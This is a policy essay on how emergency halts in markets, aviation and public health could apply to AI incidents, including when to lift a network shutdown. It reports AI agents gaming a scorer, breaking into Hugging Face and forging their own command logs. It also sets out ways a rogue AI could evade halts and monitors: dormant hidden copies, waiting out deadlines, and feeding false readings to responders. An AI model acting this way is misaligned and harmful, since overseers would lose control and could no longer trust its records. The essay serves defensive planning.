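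The order was based on the Public Health Service Act and did not depend on anything WHO had said. The act lets CDC's director suspend entry to the US when there is a serious danger that a disease abroad will be brought into the country. The regulation that implements this power dates from September 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### The American withdrawal from WHO

By the time of the Ebola declaration, the US considered itself outside WHO. President Trump announced the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and the formal notice followed two days later. CDC announced on 22 January 2026 that the withdrawal was complete (*United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026).

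Whether the US has legally left WHO is less clear. WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the US joined in 1948 it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice if it paid its dues in full for the current fiscal year. In January 2026 it owed at least $133 million. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* argues that payment is a condition of leaving and that the US is therefore still a member.

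WHO's executive board avoided the question of US withdrawal in February, according to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). The US stayed away from the assembly in May. Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* reports that the US has lost its voting rights for the 2027 assembly because of unpaid dues, which would make little sense if it had already left. Whatever its legal status, the US takes no part in WHO's work in practice.

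The US rejected the 2024 amendments to the health regulations on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. According to *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a release from the US health department (HHS), the amendments would otherwise have applied regardless of the withdrawal. The pandemic emergency level therefore does not apply to the US. The rejection leaves the older text in place, so Article 43 still binds the US if it is still a member. If it has left, its duties under the regulations are harder to determine.

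The release also said that the amendments would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) reports that experts told FactCheck.org this was plainly wrong. Ten months later, WHO was asking governments not to restrict travel. WHO drew this kind of objection even though it can only give advice, so an international AI authority should expect the same, even if its powers are just as modest.

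WHO membership alone does not make a government follow the advice. The US was a member in 2015 and was not among the 58 states that went beyond the Ebola advice, and it imposed its travel ban after withdrawing. But Canada, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia restricted entry in both outbreaks without leaving WHO. A government's past behaviour may be a better guide to whether it will follow the advice.

### How advice can still have force

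Governments and courts relied on WHO's declarations during COVID-19, as Khabook notes, even though the regulations do not require states to link their own emergency powers to a declaration.

However, governments used WHO's emergency declarations selectively. During COVID-19, they cited the declaration to justify restrictions but disregarded WHO's advice on travel. In May 2026, the first bans also came within two days of the declaration. Some governments might have acted anyway, because Congo had announced the outbreak on 15 May, but Reuters reports that the declaration prompted them to tighten their rules. The declarations seem to have given governments a reason to act without having much influence on what they did.

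National courts can restrain governments in ways that WHO cannot. The US arranged to build a quarantine facility for Americans on a Kenyan military base, with no role for Kenya's health authorities. A Kenyan High Court suspended the plan, Khabook reports, whereas WHO could only have objected to it.

The other two precedents rely on authority that people have to obey.

| Measure | Who decides | Who has to obey | What happens if they refuse |
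|---|---|---|---|
| Halt in US share trading | An automatic rule that the exchanges adopted and the SEC approved | Exchanges and their member firms | The SEC can penalise an exchange, and an exchange can discipline its members |
| Closure of national airspace | The national government or its aviation authority | Every civil aircraft in that airspace | Penalties under national law, or interception by fighters |
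| WHO's temporary recommendations | The Director-General | Nobody | Criticism from WHO and other states |

An exchange cannot keep trading through a halt it considers unwise. Its members accepted the rule when they joined, and US law requires the exchange to enforce it. Air traffic control orders are binding because each state controls its own airspace. The US could order 4,500 aircraft to land, but it depended on Canada's cooperation for many of the flights it turned away.

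The binding emergency powers in aviation and stock markets both come from national law. In finance, the closest example to an international arrangement is the link between the stock exchanges and CME, which have different regulators, but both regulators are American. An AI authority that covered several countries would be more like WHO, whose emergency advice does not bind states, unless each country made the authority's decisions binding under its own law.

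### Too much disconnection or too little

In both Ebola outbreaks, the governments that departed from WHO's travel advice restricted travel more than WHO recommended. Many governments were quick to protect their own populations, even when this harmed other countries, but slower to pay for stopping the virus at its source. The US had cancelled about 80 percent of its development agency's global health awards, according to Khabook. The EU provided €15 million and an air bridge for emergency supplies, and Germany pledged about €160 million in broader development aid for Congo and Uganda, but teams in the field still lacked resources.

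An AI emergency would probably produce the same combination. If an AI agent were spreading from data centres in one country, other governments could order their network operators to block traffic from there, which would look decisive and need nobody else's agreement. The country with the data centres would be more likely to hesitate, because it would have to shut down its own companies' computers, partly for the benefit of foreigners.

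Disconnection could hurt the country that orders it, which should make governments more careful about it than about travel bans. Jordan could bar travellers from Congo with little harm to itself, but a country that blocked a large American cloud provider might lose access to its own hospital records and payment systems. However, many governments accepted heavy losses in tourism and trade to restrict travel during COVID-19, so a frightened government might accept the harm from disconnection too.

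Blocking traffic might also be more useful than a travel ban. Khabook cites studies of past outbreaks in which travel restrictions delayed the spread of disease but did not prevent it. A few hours' delay would hardly matter in an epidemic lasting months, but it could give companies time to fix the weakness that an AI agent was exploiting. But an agent could route its traffic through a third country, much as travellers use unmonitored crossings, and a blanket block could stop investigators from exchanging evidence with the developer.

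Uncoordinated disconnection therefore seems the more likely failure in countries that host few of the affected computers. In the US and China, which have much of the world's computing power, a refusal to halt is probably the greater danger. A refusal would also damage containment more, because the agent would keep the computers it was running on.

An agreement could make governments less tempted to disconnect a whole country by giving them a narrower step they can take immediately, such as blocking addresses that investigators had linked to the agent. WHO has moved towards recommending narrower steps of this kind for Ebola. In May it said countries outside the affected region did not need entry screening. By late November it was recommending targeted measures to identify and assess travellers who might have been exposed, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging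 better security and faster research* (2026).

Governments could also write the limits into national law. An international alarm would let officials block traffic, but only in the ways the international body had recommended, and courts could enforce that limit. Officials would then find it harder to cite the alarm while ignoring the advice. They might still turn to an older and broader law, as the US did in May 2026, so legislatures would have to restrict those powers too. Few are likely to do so before an AI emergency happens.

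## When and how a halt is lifted

A government that disconnects its networks during an AI emergency will have to decide when to reconnect them. In other fields, some halts end after a period that officials set in advance. Others last until there is evidence that the hazard has gone. A halt can also end while the hazard is still present, if new protections make it safe enough to resume.

### Markets reopen by the clock, then by auction

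The 15-minute length of a US market-wide trading halt is a minimum, because the auction that reopens each share can take several more minutes.

During the halt most exchanges accept new orders and cancellations without carrying out any trades. The auction then finds the price at which the most shares can change hands. At any given price, that number is the smaller of two totals:

shares traded = min(shares buyers would take at that price, shares sellers would offer at that price)

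Suppose buyers have ordered 300 shares at up to $50, 400 at up to $49 and 500 at up to $48. Sellers have offered 200 shares at $47 or more, 400 at $48 or more and 300 at $49 or more.

| Price | Buyers would take | Sellers would offer | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 300 | 900 | 300 |
| $49 | 700 | 900 | 700 |
| $48 | 1,200 | 600 | 600 |
| $47 | 1,200 | 200 | 200 |

More shares can trade at $49 than at any other price, so all 700 trade at that price and 200 remain unsold. In ordinary trading, a rush of sell orders uses up the best bids one after another, and the price drops with each. An auction instead brings all the waiting buyers and sellers together at once.

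At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a firm called a designated market maker runs the auction for each stock and trades with its own money if the orders do not balance. According to NYSE, these firms took part in 25 percent more auctions than usual on 9 and 12 March 2020. NYSE also claimed that the auctions produced reliable prices, but this needs some caution because the exchange was promoting its own system.

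The MWCB Working Group found that the reopening auctions of March 2020 were smaller than normal opening auctions, mainly because many stocks had already opened that day. Together, the opening and reopening auctions handled about as many shares as the opening auctions of January. The five most active firms usually accounted for a larger percentage of trading in the reopening auctions than in the opening ones, so the restart depended heavily on a few firms being willing to trade.

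Shares reopened fastest on 18 March, the only day the halt came after hours of normal trading. Traders had also been through three earlier halts by then. The restart was roughest on 16 March, when the halt came one second after the opening and most large shares had no opening price yet. Trading in many individual shares soon paused again, more often because prices were rising too fast than because they were falling too fast.

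The end of a trading halt depends on both a set time and checks on whether each part of the market is ready. Some exchanges delayed a reopening auction if its price would have been extreme. Funds that reopened under this rule were less likely to need another pause within half an hour, and Nasdaq later adopted the rule. Futures now reopen five minutes before shares, so that traders have a recent price to go by.

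A fixed time limit suits trading halts because there is no hazard to remove before the market reopens. If bad news justifies lower prices, the market should reopen lower. The halt only has to give people time to read the news and send in their orders. The exchanges shortened it in 1996 because technology had made large order imbalances easier to handle. For an AI incident, the equivalent would be the time investigators need to find out what happened, which nobody can state in advance.

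Reopening also needs rehearsal. In 2019 the exchanges ran their first test of reopening the day after a 20 percent fall had closed the market. While preparing for it, they discovered that they had different plans for doing this. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the month of the four halts. Cloud companies in different countries would probably find many more differences between their plans for lifting a halt.

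### The staged return of flights in September 2001

On 12 September 2001 the FAA's Command Center announced a plan for resuming flights but no timetable. Each airport had to report to the local FAA manager that it had put new security measures in place, and flights could resume once enough airports had done so. The table follows the day-by-day account in AIN (2007).

| Date | Who could fly | Main conditions |
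|---|---|---|
| 11 September | Medical, military and police flights | The FAA received the name and social security number of everyone on board |
| 12 September | Diverted airliners with their original passengers, and flights to move crews and empty aircraft | Only to airports that had certified their security |
| 13 September | Airlines and many charter and cargo operators, from 11 a.m. | The first list had 52 certified airports; within three hours it had at least 200 |
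| 14 September | The remaining charter operators, and private aircraft | Private pilots had to fly under instrument rules and avoid most airports near New York and Washington |
| 16 September | Private flights to and from Britain, Canada, Mexico, Japan and the Bahamas | No stops on the way |

On 18 September private pilots navigating by sight were still grounded everywhere except Alaska. Reagan National, the airport closest to central Washington, reopened to airlines on 4 October with a limited schedule. Private aircraft could not return there until 2005, and then only under strict conditions.

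Officials could not prove that no more hijackers were waiting, so they made hijacking harder. Airlines had to search each aircraft before boarding, passengers could no longer carry knives of any length, and only people with tickets could pass the security checkpoints. Stronger cockpit doors and federal screeners came later. The first measures were fairly crude, but airports could introduce them within two days.

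The order in which flights resumed depended roughly on how well officials could check each type of flight and how much damage it could do. Airlines used airports with security staff, while a private pilot could take off from a small field without a security check. Reagan National is so close to the White House and the Pentagon that fighters would have had little time to stop an aircraft that turned towards either building.

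The process was disorderly. Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta had announced that private aircraft could also fly again from 11 a.m. on 13 September, but he reversed the decision at about that time because of concerns at the FBI and CIA. Crop dusters were cleared to fly and then grounded again on 16 September, probably because officials feared that terrorists could use them to spread chemicals. Because flights returned in stages, officials could correct such mistakes without grounding the airlines again.

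Lifting the halt was also slow. Controllers had cleared the sky in about two and a half hours, but by 4:30 p.m. on 13 September, more than two days after the order to land, only 250 commercial aircraft were flying. There was already considerable pressure to speed up. An association of business aircraft owners asked its members to protest by letter and telephone, and on 15 September Continental Airlines announced that it would lay off as many as 12,000 people.

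### The ground stop of November 2026

The nationwide ground stop of 13 November 2026 was much shorter because the cause turned out to be a technical fault. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that it began at about 3:30 p.m., when instability spread across 17 of the FAA's 22 regional centres. A flood of data, with roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, had overwhelmed old equipment. Engineers traced the flood to a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where L3Harris, the FAA's network contractor, had been installing a new router. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked both sites.

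Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. That evening, the Homeland Security secretary said no cyberattack was linked to the stop (Shepardson, *US lifts nationwide flight shutdown caused by communications failure*).

The FAA knew where the fault was but not exactly what had caused it, and two days later it still described the root cause as under investigation. On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper wire to fibre. The head of the FAA blamed a badly installed router combined with a flaw in a fibre line, according to Newsday's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). The manufacturer said the router had worked as the installer had configured it.

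Reopening before anyone fully understood the fault was reasonable, because the network was stable and the FAA could easily have stopped departures again. After flights had resumed, the agency went through more than 60 similar routers and switched off the function that had caused the flood. In 2001, new protections came before flights resumed. The difference makes sense because attackers might have tried another method, which was not a risk with a faulty router.

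Flights did not return to normal as soon as the stop was lifted, because crews and aircraft were in the wrong places. Only a limited number of domestic flights left that night. ABC News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (2026) reports more than 2,500 cancellations the next day, citing the tracking website FlightAware. The data company Cirium listed 3,262 of that day's departures as cancelled or not flying by 8:30 a.m., according to Airways' *U.S. Flight Disruption Continues After FAA Lifts Ground Stop*. Scripps News' *FAA says air travel is safe as airlines clear backlog* (2026) reports that officials expected schedules to recover by the end of Sunday. A halt of less than five hours caused about two days of disruption. Estimates of the cost of an AI halt should include the recovery as well as the hours offline.

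Investigators of an AI incident could seldom rule out an attack quickly, as OpenAI's slow discovery of the Hugging Face break-in suggests. If officials had to rule out an attack before lifting a network halt, the halt might last for days even when the cause was an accident.

### The ash cloud of 2010

In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull sent ash across northern Europe. Ash can melt inside a jet engine and stop it, and international guidance at the time was to avoid ash altogether. From 15 April authorities closed most of the airspace there. Airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights, and the closures affected roughly 10 million passengers.

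Flights resumed while the volcano was still erupting. Airlines had flown test flights without finding damage and complained that the rule was too strict. Regulators and engine makers then agreed on how much ash an engine could tolerate. On 20 April Britain's Civil Aviation Authority allowed flights where the forecast concentration was below 2 milligrams per cubic metre, with extra inspections in areas that still had some ash. In May it allowed flights of limited duration at up to 4 milligrams.

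When the crisis began, regulators had a rule for closing the airspace but no practical rule for reopening it. As long as the rules allowed no ash, the closure could end only when the wind changed or the eruption stopped. Regulators had to set a tolerable level of ash in less than a week, under heavy commercial pressure. The limit had some technical support, but it would have been better to set it before the eruption, when nobody was losing money from a closure.

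The same approach has limited use for an AI system that copies itself, because a single surviving copy could produce thousands, whereas ash increases only if the volcano produces more. The number of copies at reopening would therefore be a poor guide to the danger a day later. A tolerable level might work for a weak agent that ordinary security software can keep under control, much as companies tolerate some common malware.

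### How health emergencies end

A disease also multiplies, so health authorities need a stricter test. Under the health regulations, the advice that comes with an emergency expires after three months, but the emergency itself continues until the Director-General, after hearing the committee, decides that it no longer meets the definition.

#### Counting 42 days

The test for declaring an Ebola outbreak over is unusually precise. Officials wait 42 days after the last patient has tested negative twice or had a safe burial. That is twice the longest time between infection and illness, which is 21 days.

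Waiting 21 days would be enough if health workers knew every person the last patient had met. The second 21 days allow for a missed contact. If the last known patient infected someone nobody was monitoring, that person would fall ill by about day 21 and might infect others, who would mostly fall ill by about day 42. At least one of them would probably reach a clinic. The rule therefore depends on reasonably good surveillance as well as on the incubation period, because where nobody is testing, 42 days without a reported case is little evidence that the outbreak is over.

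Uganda met the test in 2026. It had detected no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO, and its outbreak officially ended 42 days later, on 27 August. By mid-November Kenya and Nigeria had started their own countdowns.

Ebola has returned even after this 42-day wait. The virus can survive for months in parts of the body that the immune system does not reach well, such as the testes, and a recovered patient can occasionally pass it on. WHO declared Liberia free of Ebola in May 2015, and new cases appeared at the end of June. In 2021 Guinea had an outbreak whose virus was almost identical to the one from the West African epidemic. The most likely explanation is that a survivor had carried it for more than five years. WHO recommends at least 90 days of closer surveillance after the 42 days, which helps catch new cases early but could not have covered the five years before Guinea's outbreak.

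#### Mpox and polio

Both mpox emergencies ended while the disease was still circulating. Tedros ended the 2022 emergency in May 2023, when reported cases in the latest three months were almost 90 percent lower than in the previous three. He ended the second in September 2025, after sustained declines in cases and deaths in the worst-affected countries. Both times, WHO kept longer-term advice in place so that countries would keep looking for the disease.

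No numerical threshold required officials to end either mpox emergency. They judged each time that the outbreak was no longer extraordinary and that countries could manage it with ordinary public health measures. This flexibility leaves room for disagreement about what is manageable. A different strain of the virus led to the second emergency 15 months after the first ended. Ending the first emergency did not necessarily cause the second, but the second shows that a risk can remain after an emergency is lifted.

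Polio has been an emergency since May 2014. The wild virus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and strains derived from the oral vaccine cause outbreaks elsewhere. Most infected people never feel ill, and only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread for a long time before anybody notices. To certify a region as free of wild polio, experts have traditionally required at least three years without a case, compared with 42 days for Ebola. Officials have to wait longer to be confident that a hazard is gone when it is harder to detect.

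The committee has met more than 40 times about polio, usually every three months, and the emergency has continued each time. Under the regulations, temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration, which would have been in 2015. WHO has kept renewing them anyway. It has a decent argument for this, since stopping could weaken a campaign that is close to success. But an expiry date restrains the holder of a power only if somebody enforces it, and governments learn little from the word "emergency" after more than 12 years.

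#### Ebola in late November 2026

The Congolese outbreak was far from over when the committee met on 17 November. According to WHO, 48 of the 68 health zones that had reported cases still had active transmission. Two provinces had gone more than 42 days without a case. But 452 of the 720 deaths in the previous three weeks had occurred outside treatment centres, so health workers were not finding many patients before they died. On 18 November Tedros kept the emergency in force, and a week later he issued new recommendations.

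They called for more intensive work where cases were rising and for faster trials of vaccines and treatments, Xinhua reports. An approved vaccine would add protection and might allow neighbouring countries to relax some precautions before the last case in Congo. Until one is approved, the emergency can end only if there is evidence that transmission has fallen or stopped. The three-month limit has been useful here mainly because it makes officials reconsider their advice, which changed with the outbreak between May and November.

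### Removing an AI system before reconnecting

Officials could not simply apply the 42-day rule to AI, because the rule depends on a known limit to how long an infection can stay silent, and a dormant copy of an AI system has no such limit. A file can sit on a disk for years without changing. After waiting 42 days, or even 42 weeks, officials would know only that no copy had been active in places they could observe. A copy might still start the day after they reconnected the network. Guinea's outbreak of 2021 is perhaps the closest medical parallel, since the virus seems to have persisted in a survivor's body, but a virus cannot time its return, as an AI system might be able to.

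Gruetzemacher argues that officials must remove the threat before they relax containment. Otherwise the danger returns to roughly its earlier level, and everyone has gone through the disruption of the halt for nothing.

One of Gruetzemacher's scenarios shows how a capable system might prepare for this:

1. Before people contain it, the system splits up its weights and hides the parts on many household devices, using stolen passwords.
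2. A small program with access to those devices watches news and messages for signs that officials are relaxing the restrictions.
3. When it finds them, it starts the system again with instructions that the system wrote in advance.

The revived system would also have information about how the first attempt failed. This thought experiment assumes a system that is good at both hacking and long-term planning. Gruetzemacher concedes that running a large model across scattered household devices might need too much computation and be very slow. But a rogue agent might restart without such an elaborate plan, since many programs start automatically when a computer comes back on.

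Removing the threat may be simple after an accident. If several AI systems are out of control because of the way they communicate, switching off the channel they use might be enough, much as L3Harris blocked two sites in November. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode" that allows only diagnostic checks until investigators have confirmed that the threat is gone.

An adversarial system would be much harder to remove, because it could hide or deceive the people looking for it. One proposal is to send another AI to hunt it down, but that AI would probably need as much freedom as its target to be effective, so people would have two powerful systems to control. Gruetzemacher thinks the only sure method is to leave some or all of the containment in place indefinitely. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would almost certainly work, but Gruetzemacher doubts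 that governments would do something so costly unless the damage were already close to existential.

A halt does more harm the longer it lasts. A few days without digital infrastructure could disrupt supply chains across a country or the whole world, according to Gruetzemacher, and losing electricity would be worse. A dormant AI system would show no sign of activity, so each quiet day would make the halt look less necessary. Airlines persuaded regulators to reconsider the ash rule within a week even though the volcano was visibly erupting, and officials defending a network shutdown would have no such visible evidence of danger.

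Gruetzemacher is right about the order of the steps but offers no practical test of when removal is complete. Nobody could search every phone and household computer in a country. If officials had to be certain before relaxing anything, they could never lift a serious halt, and in practice they would abandon the rule under pressure. It would be safer to plan to reopen with some risk remaining.

New protections are the most promising basis for lifting a halt, because they do not require proof that every copy of the system is gone. Investigators would identify how the system had spread, and companies would repair the weakness and replace stolen passwords before reconnecting. A copy that became active later could then not spread by the same route. This would work well against a simple agent that relies on one flaw, but a more capable system might find another, so the repair would reduce the danger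 without removing it.

The return of flights in 2001 suggests how to organise reconnection. Each data centre could reconnect once it had made the repairs, as each airport reopened once it had introduced the new security measures. Reconnecting a few sites first would show whether any copy of the AI revived while we could still disconnect them quickly. The largest AI data centres should probably reconnect last, for the same reason that Reagan National reopened last. A revived copy on household devices might be slow and fairly weak, but it would become much more dangerous if it gained access to thousands of specialised chips.

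An outside body should check the repairs, because a company losing money during the halt has a strong incentive to declare itself ready. Officials would also need to keep monitoring for longer than seems necessary, as WHO recommends after Ebola outbreaks, and to keep the power to stop individual sites again without a new negotiation.

The agreement could let small halts expire after a set time. If an automatic limit isolated one group of machines, for example, they could reconnect after an hour unless somebody found evidence of a wider problem. For larger halts, officials should have to review the decision and give their reasons by a deadline, but the network should not reconnect just because the deadline has passed, since an AI system could wait until then.

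## What changes when the hazard can adapt

Health authorities and ash forecasters mostly deal with hazards that don't respond to the emergency plan, and parts of their arrangements work only for that reason. An AI system, unlike a virus or a volcano, might wait for a deadline to pass.

### Three kinds of hazard

Volcanic ash is the simplest kind of hazard. It drifts with the wind whether or not anyone closes the airspace, so a closure doesn't make the forecast less accurate.

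A virus changes in response to what people do, but without a plan. Its copies differ slightly, and those that spread best under the conditions become more common, so heavy use of a drug can favour strains that resist it. Health workers may then need a new drug, but the virus cannot learn what they intend to do and work around it. Ash and viruses are both passive hazards, because neither chooses its behaviour in response to the measures taken against it.

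Hijackers are adaptive adversaries, who observe the measures taken against them and change their plans. A capable enough AI system that pursued a goal against its operators' wishes would be one too.

The emergencies WHO handles therefore belong with the hazards that evolve, and the attacks of September 2001 belong with those that plan. Stock markets are a mixed case. Every trader plans, and some may rush to sell before a halt, but few want to defeat the halt and nobody directs the panic.

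AI systems can both evolve and plan. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of its models for completing tasks by misusing the computers they ran on. In one training run, such behaviour became more common over time, much as drug resistance spreads. If developers penalised only the misbehaviour they noticed, training could favour the kinds they missed, and the finished model might also be able to plan.

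### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is probably the best-documented case of AI agents organising themselves against their operators' wishes. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block this. Each agent was supposed to work alone, break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data.

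Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass, and some found they could leave messages in a software store they all used. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July.

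Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They held these answers back because they had read the research paper describing the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had got the answers. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Over the next few days, much of the activity on the board was about how to fool the scorer. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, because many agents expected to find clues there about how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined in, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

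The agents divided up the work much as a company would. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others recruited volunteers for experiments that could crash the volunteers' own runs. Any agent could veto a plan or ask the others to hold off, although one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

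This is strong evidence that agents sharing even one service can find each other and organise without being designed to. There was another such case earlier that year. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that a separate group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a public website as a message board.

However, nearly all the agents in the July attack were copies of two models, which probably helped them understand each other's terse messages. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams when they had a tool for it. Agents from rival companies might cooperate less readily. METR could not tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. In the days METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer.

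#### What it says about shutdowns

We learn much less from the attack about whether agents would resist being shut down, which was not among the seven questions METR agreed to investigate. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but thinks something outside the agents' control probably ended their runs. The agents do not seem to have expected it. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, those that METR quotes either decided to wait or told the board that their access was gone. One guessed the service was overloaded.

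Such agents may still be hard to stop. Their goal was to pass a test, and nobody had announced a shutdown for them to plan against. Staying in operation was evidently not their main aim, since several accepted a high risk of ending their own runs so that the others could learn something. An agent that had to keep running to reach its goal might behave very differently.

An earlier assessment, METR's *Progress Report* (2026), gives more direct evidence. It covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March. METR judged that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. The agents were worse at stealth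 and at predicting what an opponent would do than at engineering. But METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and companies have since released considerably stronger models.

The various attempts to stop the agents in June and July are also informative.

| Date in 2026 | What responders did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it | Agents kept control of the software store until it failed on 4 July |
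| 5–6 July | OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weakness the agents had used | The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents had a new message board by the next day |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems | On 19 July agents running on a different model regained control of OpenAI's store, using material that earlier agents had left there |
| 20–25 July | OpenAI stopped the tests, blocked the agents' outgoing connections and their access to the store, and then stopped all use of the main model | On 29 July OpenAI found one more version from the same model family and shut it down |

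The early July repair dealt with the weakness that responders knew about, but the agents soon found another. Later measures took away the agents' connections and then the computers they ran on, leaving them much less to work with. The comparison between the repair and the later measures is imperfect because OpenAI also understood the problem far better by 20 July. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

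### Five assumptions that planning can defeat

These emergency powers assume that the hazard will not manipulate the reading that triggers them. The market-wide circuit breaker depends entirely on this assumption. Health authorities depend on it too. They may use the wrong laboratory test, but the virus does not tamper with the result. An opponent that plans ahead can keep the reading low while it prepares, or push it up when a halt would help it. The 9/11 Commission reported that in 2001 the hijackers turned off the transponders, which identify an aircraft to controllers, on three of the four aircraft.

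Some of the agents in the July attack learned to make their own records show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it examined. These cases were small tests meant to fool the scorer, with little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. But investigators depended on the same records, so a trigger for an AI halt should use measurements that the suspected system cannot edit, such as a data centre's electricity use or logs that another company keeps.

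**Publishing a rule can help an opponent evade it.** Exchanges publish their thresholds and WHO publishes its recommendations. An opponent that can plan and knows the threshold can stay just below it, or do as much as possible before anyone reaches a decision. A published paper shaped several days of the July agents' work, but it also made them wary of submitting answers they already had. Telling an opponent that a check exists may therefore deter it without revealing the details it could use to work around the check.

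**An opponent that knows a time limit can wait for it to expire.** US trading halts and WHO's temporary recommendations both have time limits. The opponent does not need a single agent that lasts that long, because one agent can hand its work to another. One of the July agents was running out of its computing allowance, so it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger allowance. The agents that regained control of the store on 19 July ran on a different model from those that had left the material behind. Officials who set a limit by how long one agent can run would probably set it too short.

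Emergency procedures in aviation and stock markets depend on responders being able to trust their communications. In September 2001, missed messages and empty offices hampered the FAA and the military, but the hijackers did not interfere with their telephones. Stock exchanges assume that a message reporting a breach is genuine and that the people on the conference call are who they say they are. An AI system with access to the responders' network could read their plans or send a false all-clear.

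OpenAI says the July agents got into Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, but they seem to have been looking for data and further access, not for news of the response. They also had trouble trusting one another's messages. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began adding cryptographic signatures to prove who wrote each message. At least 19 agents announced signing keys, but one apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

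Responders may also have to rely on AI to understand what is happening. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. METR had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. METR did not catch the model lying, but could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

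**Quiet may not mean that the danger has passed.** The 42-day rule for Ebola depends on the assumption that it does. But a capable AI system could go quiet on purpose and leave dormant copies behind. Quiet was misleading in July 2026 even though, as far as we know, nothing had planned it. Traffic on the message board dropped sharply after 12 July, but a week later agents again controlled OpenAI's software store. Responders would have learned more by searching the store for leftover passwords and keys than by watching for new messages.

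Some of these failures are more likely than others. Waiting out a published deadline takes very little skill, but forging a convincing all-clear to several governments would take a great deal. An agent might also defeat one assumption without trying, as the July agents did when they left usable material behind. Planners should probably address deadlines and leftover access first, since even a fairly weak agent could exploit them.

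### What happened when the opponent planned

The closure of US airspace is the only one of the three precedents in which people had planned an attack, so it is the best test of whether attackers' planning can defeat a halt. On the whole, the closure worked well. Controllers could act without knowing how many more aircraft the hijackers meant to seize or what they would aim at, because another attack of the same kind required an airliner in flight and that morning's orders cleared airliners from the sky. Any hijackers still waiting at an airport could no longer board a flight.

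However, the order to land depended on pilots obeying it, and the hijackers of United Flight 93 had no reason to. They had taken over the aircraft at 9:28, three minutes after the national ground stop, and were still flying it towards Washington when the order came. The aircraft crashed in Pennsylvania about 20 minutes later, after passengers who had learned of the other attacks by telephone fought back.

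As other aircraft landed, any that stayed in the air would have become easier to spot. But clearing the sky took more than two hours, so this came too late to help with Flight 93.

The hijackers also benefited from acting early, since all four of their aircraft had taken off before controllers first stopped departures. The success of the closure therefore depended on how many aircraft the hijackers had already seized, which was unrelated to how well controllers carried it out. An AI system could similarly gain access to spare computers before it did anything alarming.

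#### Resources and detection

The orders of 2001 suggest that a halt is harder to defeat when it takes away something the opponent needs than when it depends on finding the opponent. Gruetzemacher reasons similarly about AI, and expects that officials may have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately if they cannot tell which machines the AI system is using.

Detection is still unreliable. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test in which Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks against its monitoring system, ten times each. The system missed half of them on every run and caught only eight every time. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic also disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. METR thinks models of the time would have found this very hard, because Anthropic would have spotted the plan in the models' written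 reasoning.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but after the breach its engineers knew what kind of behaviour to look for. The monitoring also reads the agents' written reasoning. The July agents made no effort to disguise theirs, but an agent trying to hide from people might.

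Withdrawing an agent's passwords and access keys falls somewhere between detection and cutting off a physical resource. Axios reports that MuleSoft, a company owned by Salesforce, sells a switch that does this for a single agent or a whole company account. The company says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may well be true of the access the company controls, but the July agents found other people's passwords on the internet and, after breaking into the software store, created their own administrator accounts. Responders eventually had to remove 22 of these accounts.

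Halting a resource therefore works best when the opponent cannot easily replace it. An attacker can easily replace a stolen password but would find it very hard to replace an airliner the same day. Large groups of specialised AI chips are closer to airliners, since few organisations own them and they use a lot of electricity. If a model is small enough to run on ordinary computers, many more machines could replace the ones it loses.

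Detection is still useful, because somebody has to decide when to start the halt and how far it should reach. In 2001 controllers could halt flights without finding the remaining hijackers, but they had to know that an attack was under way.

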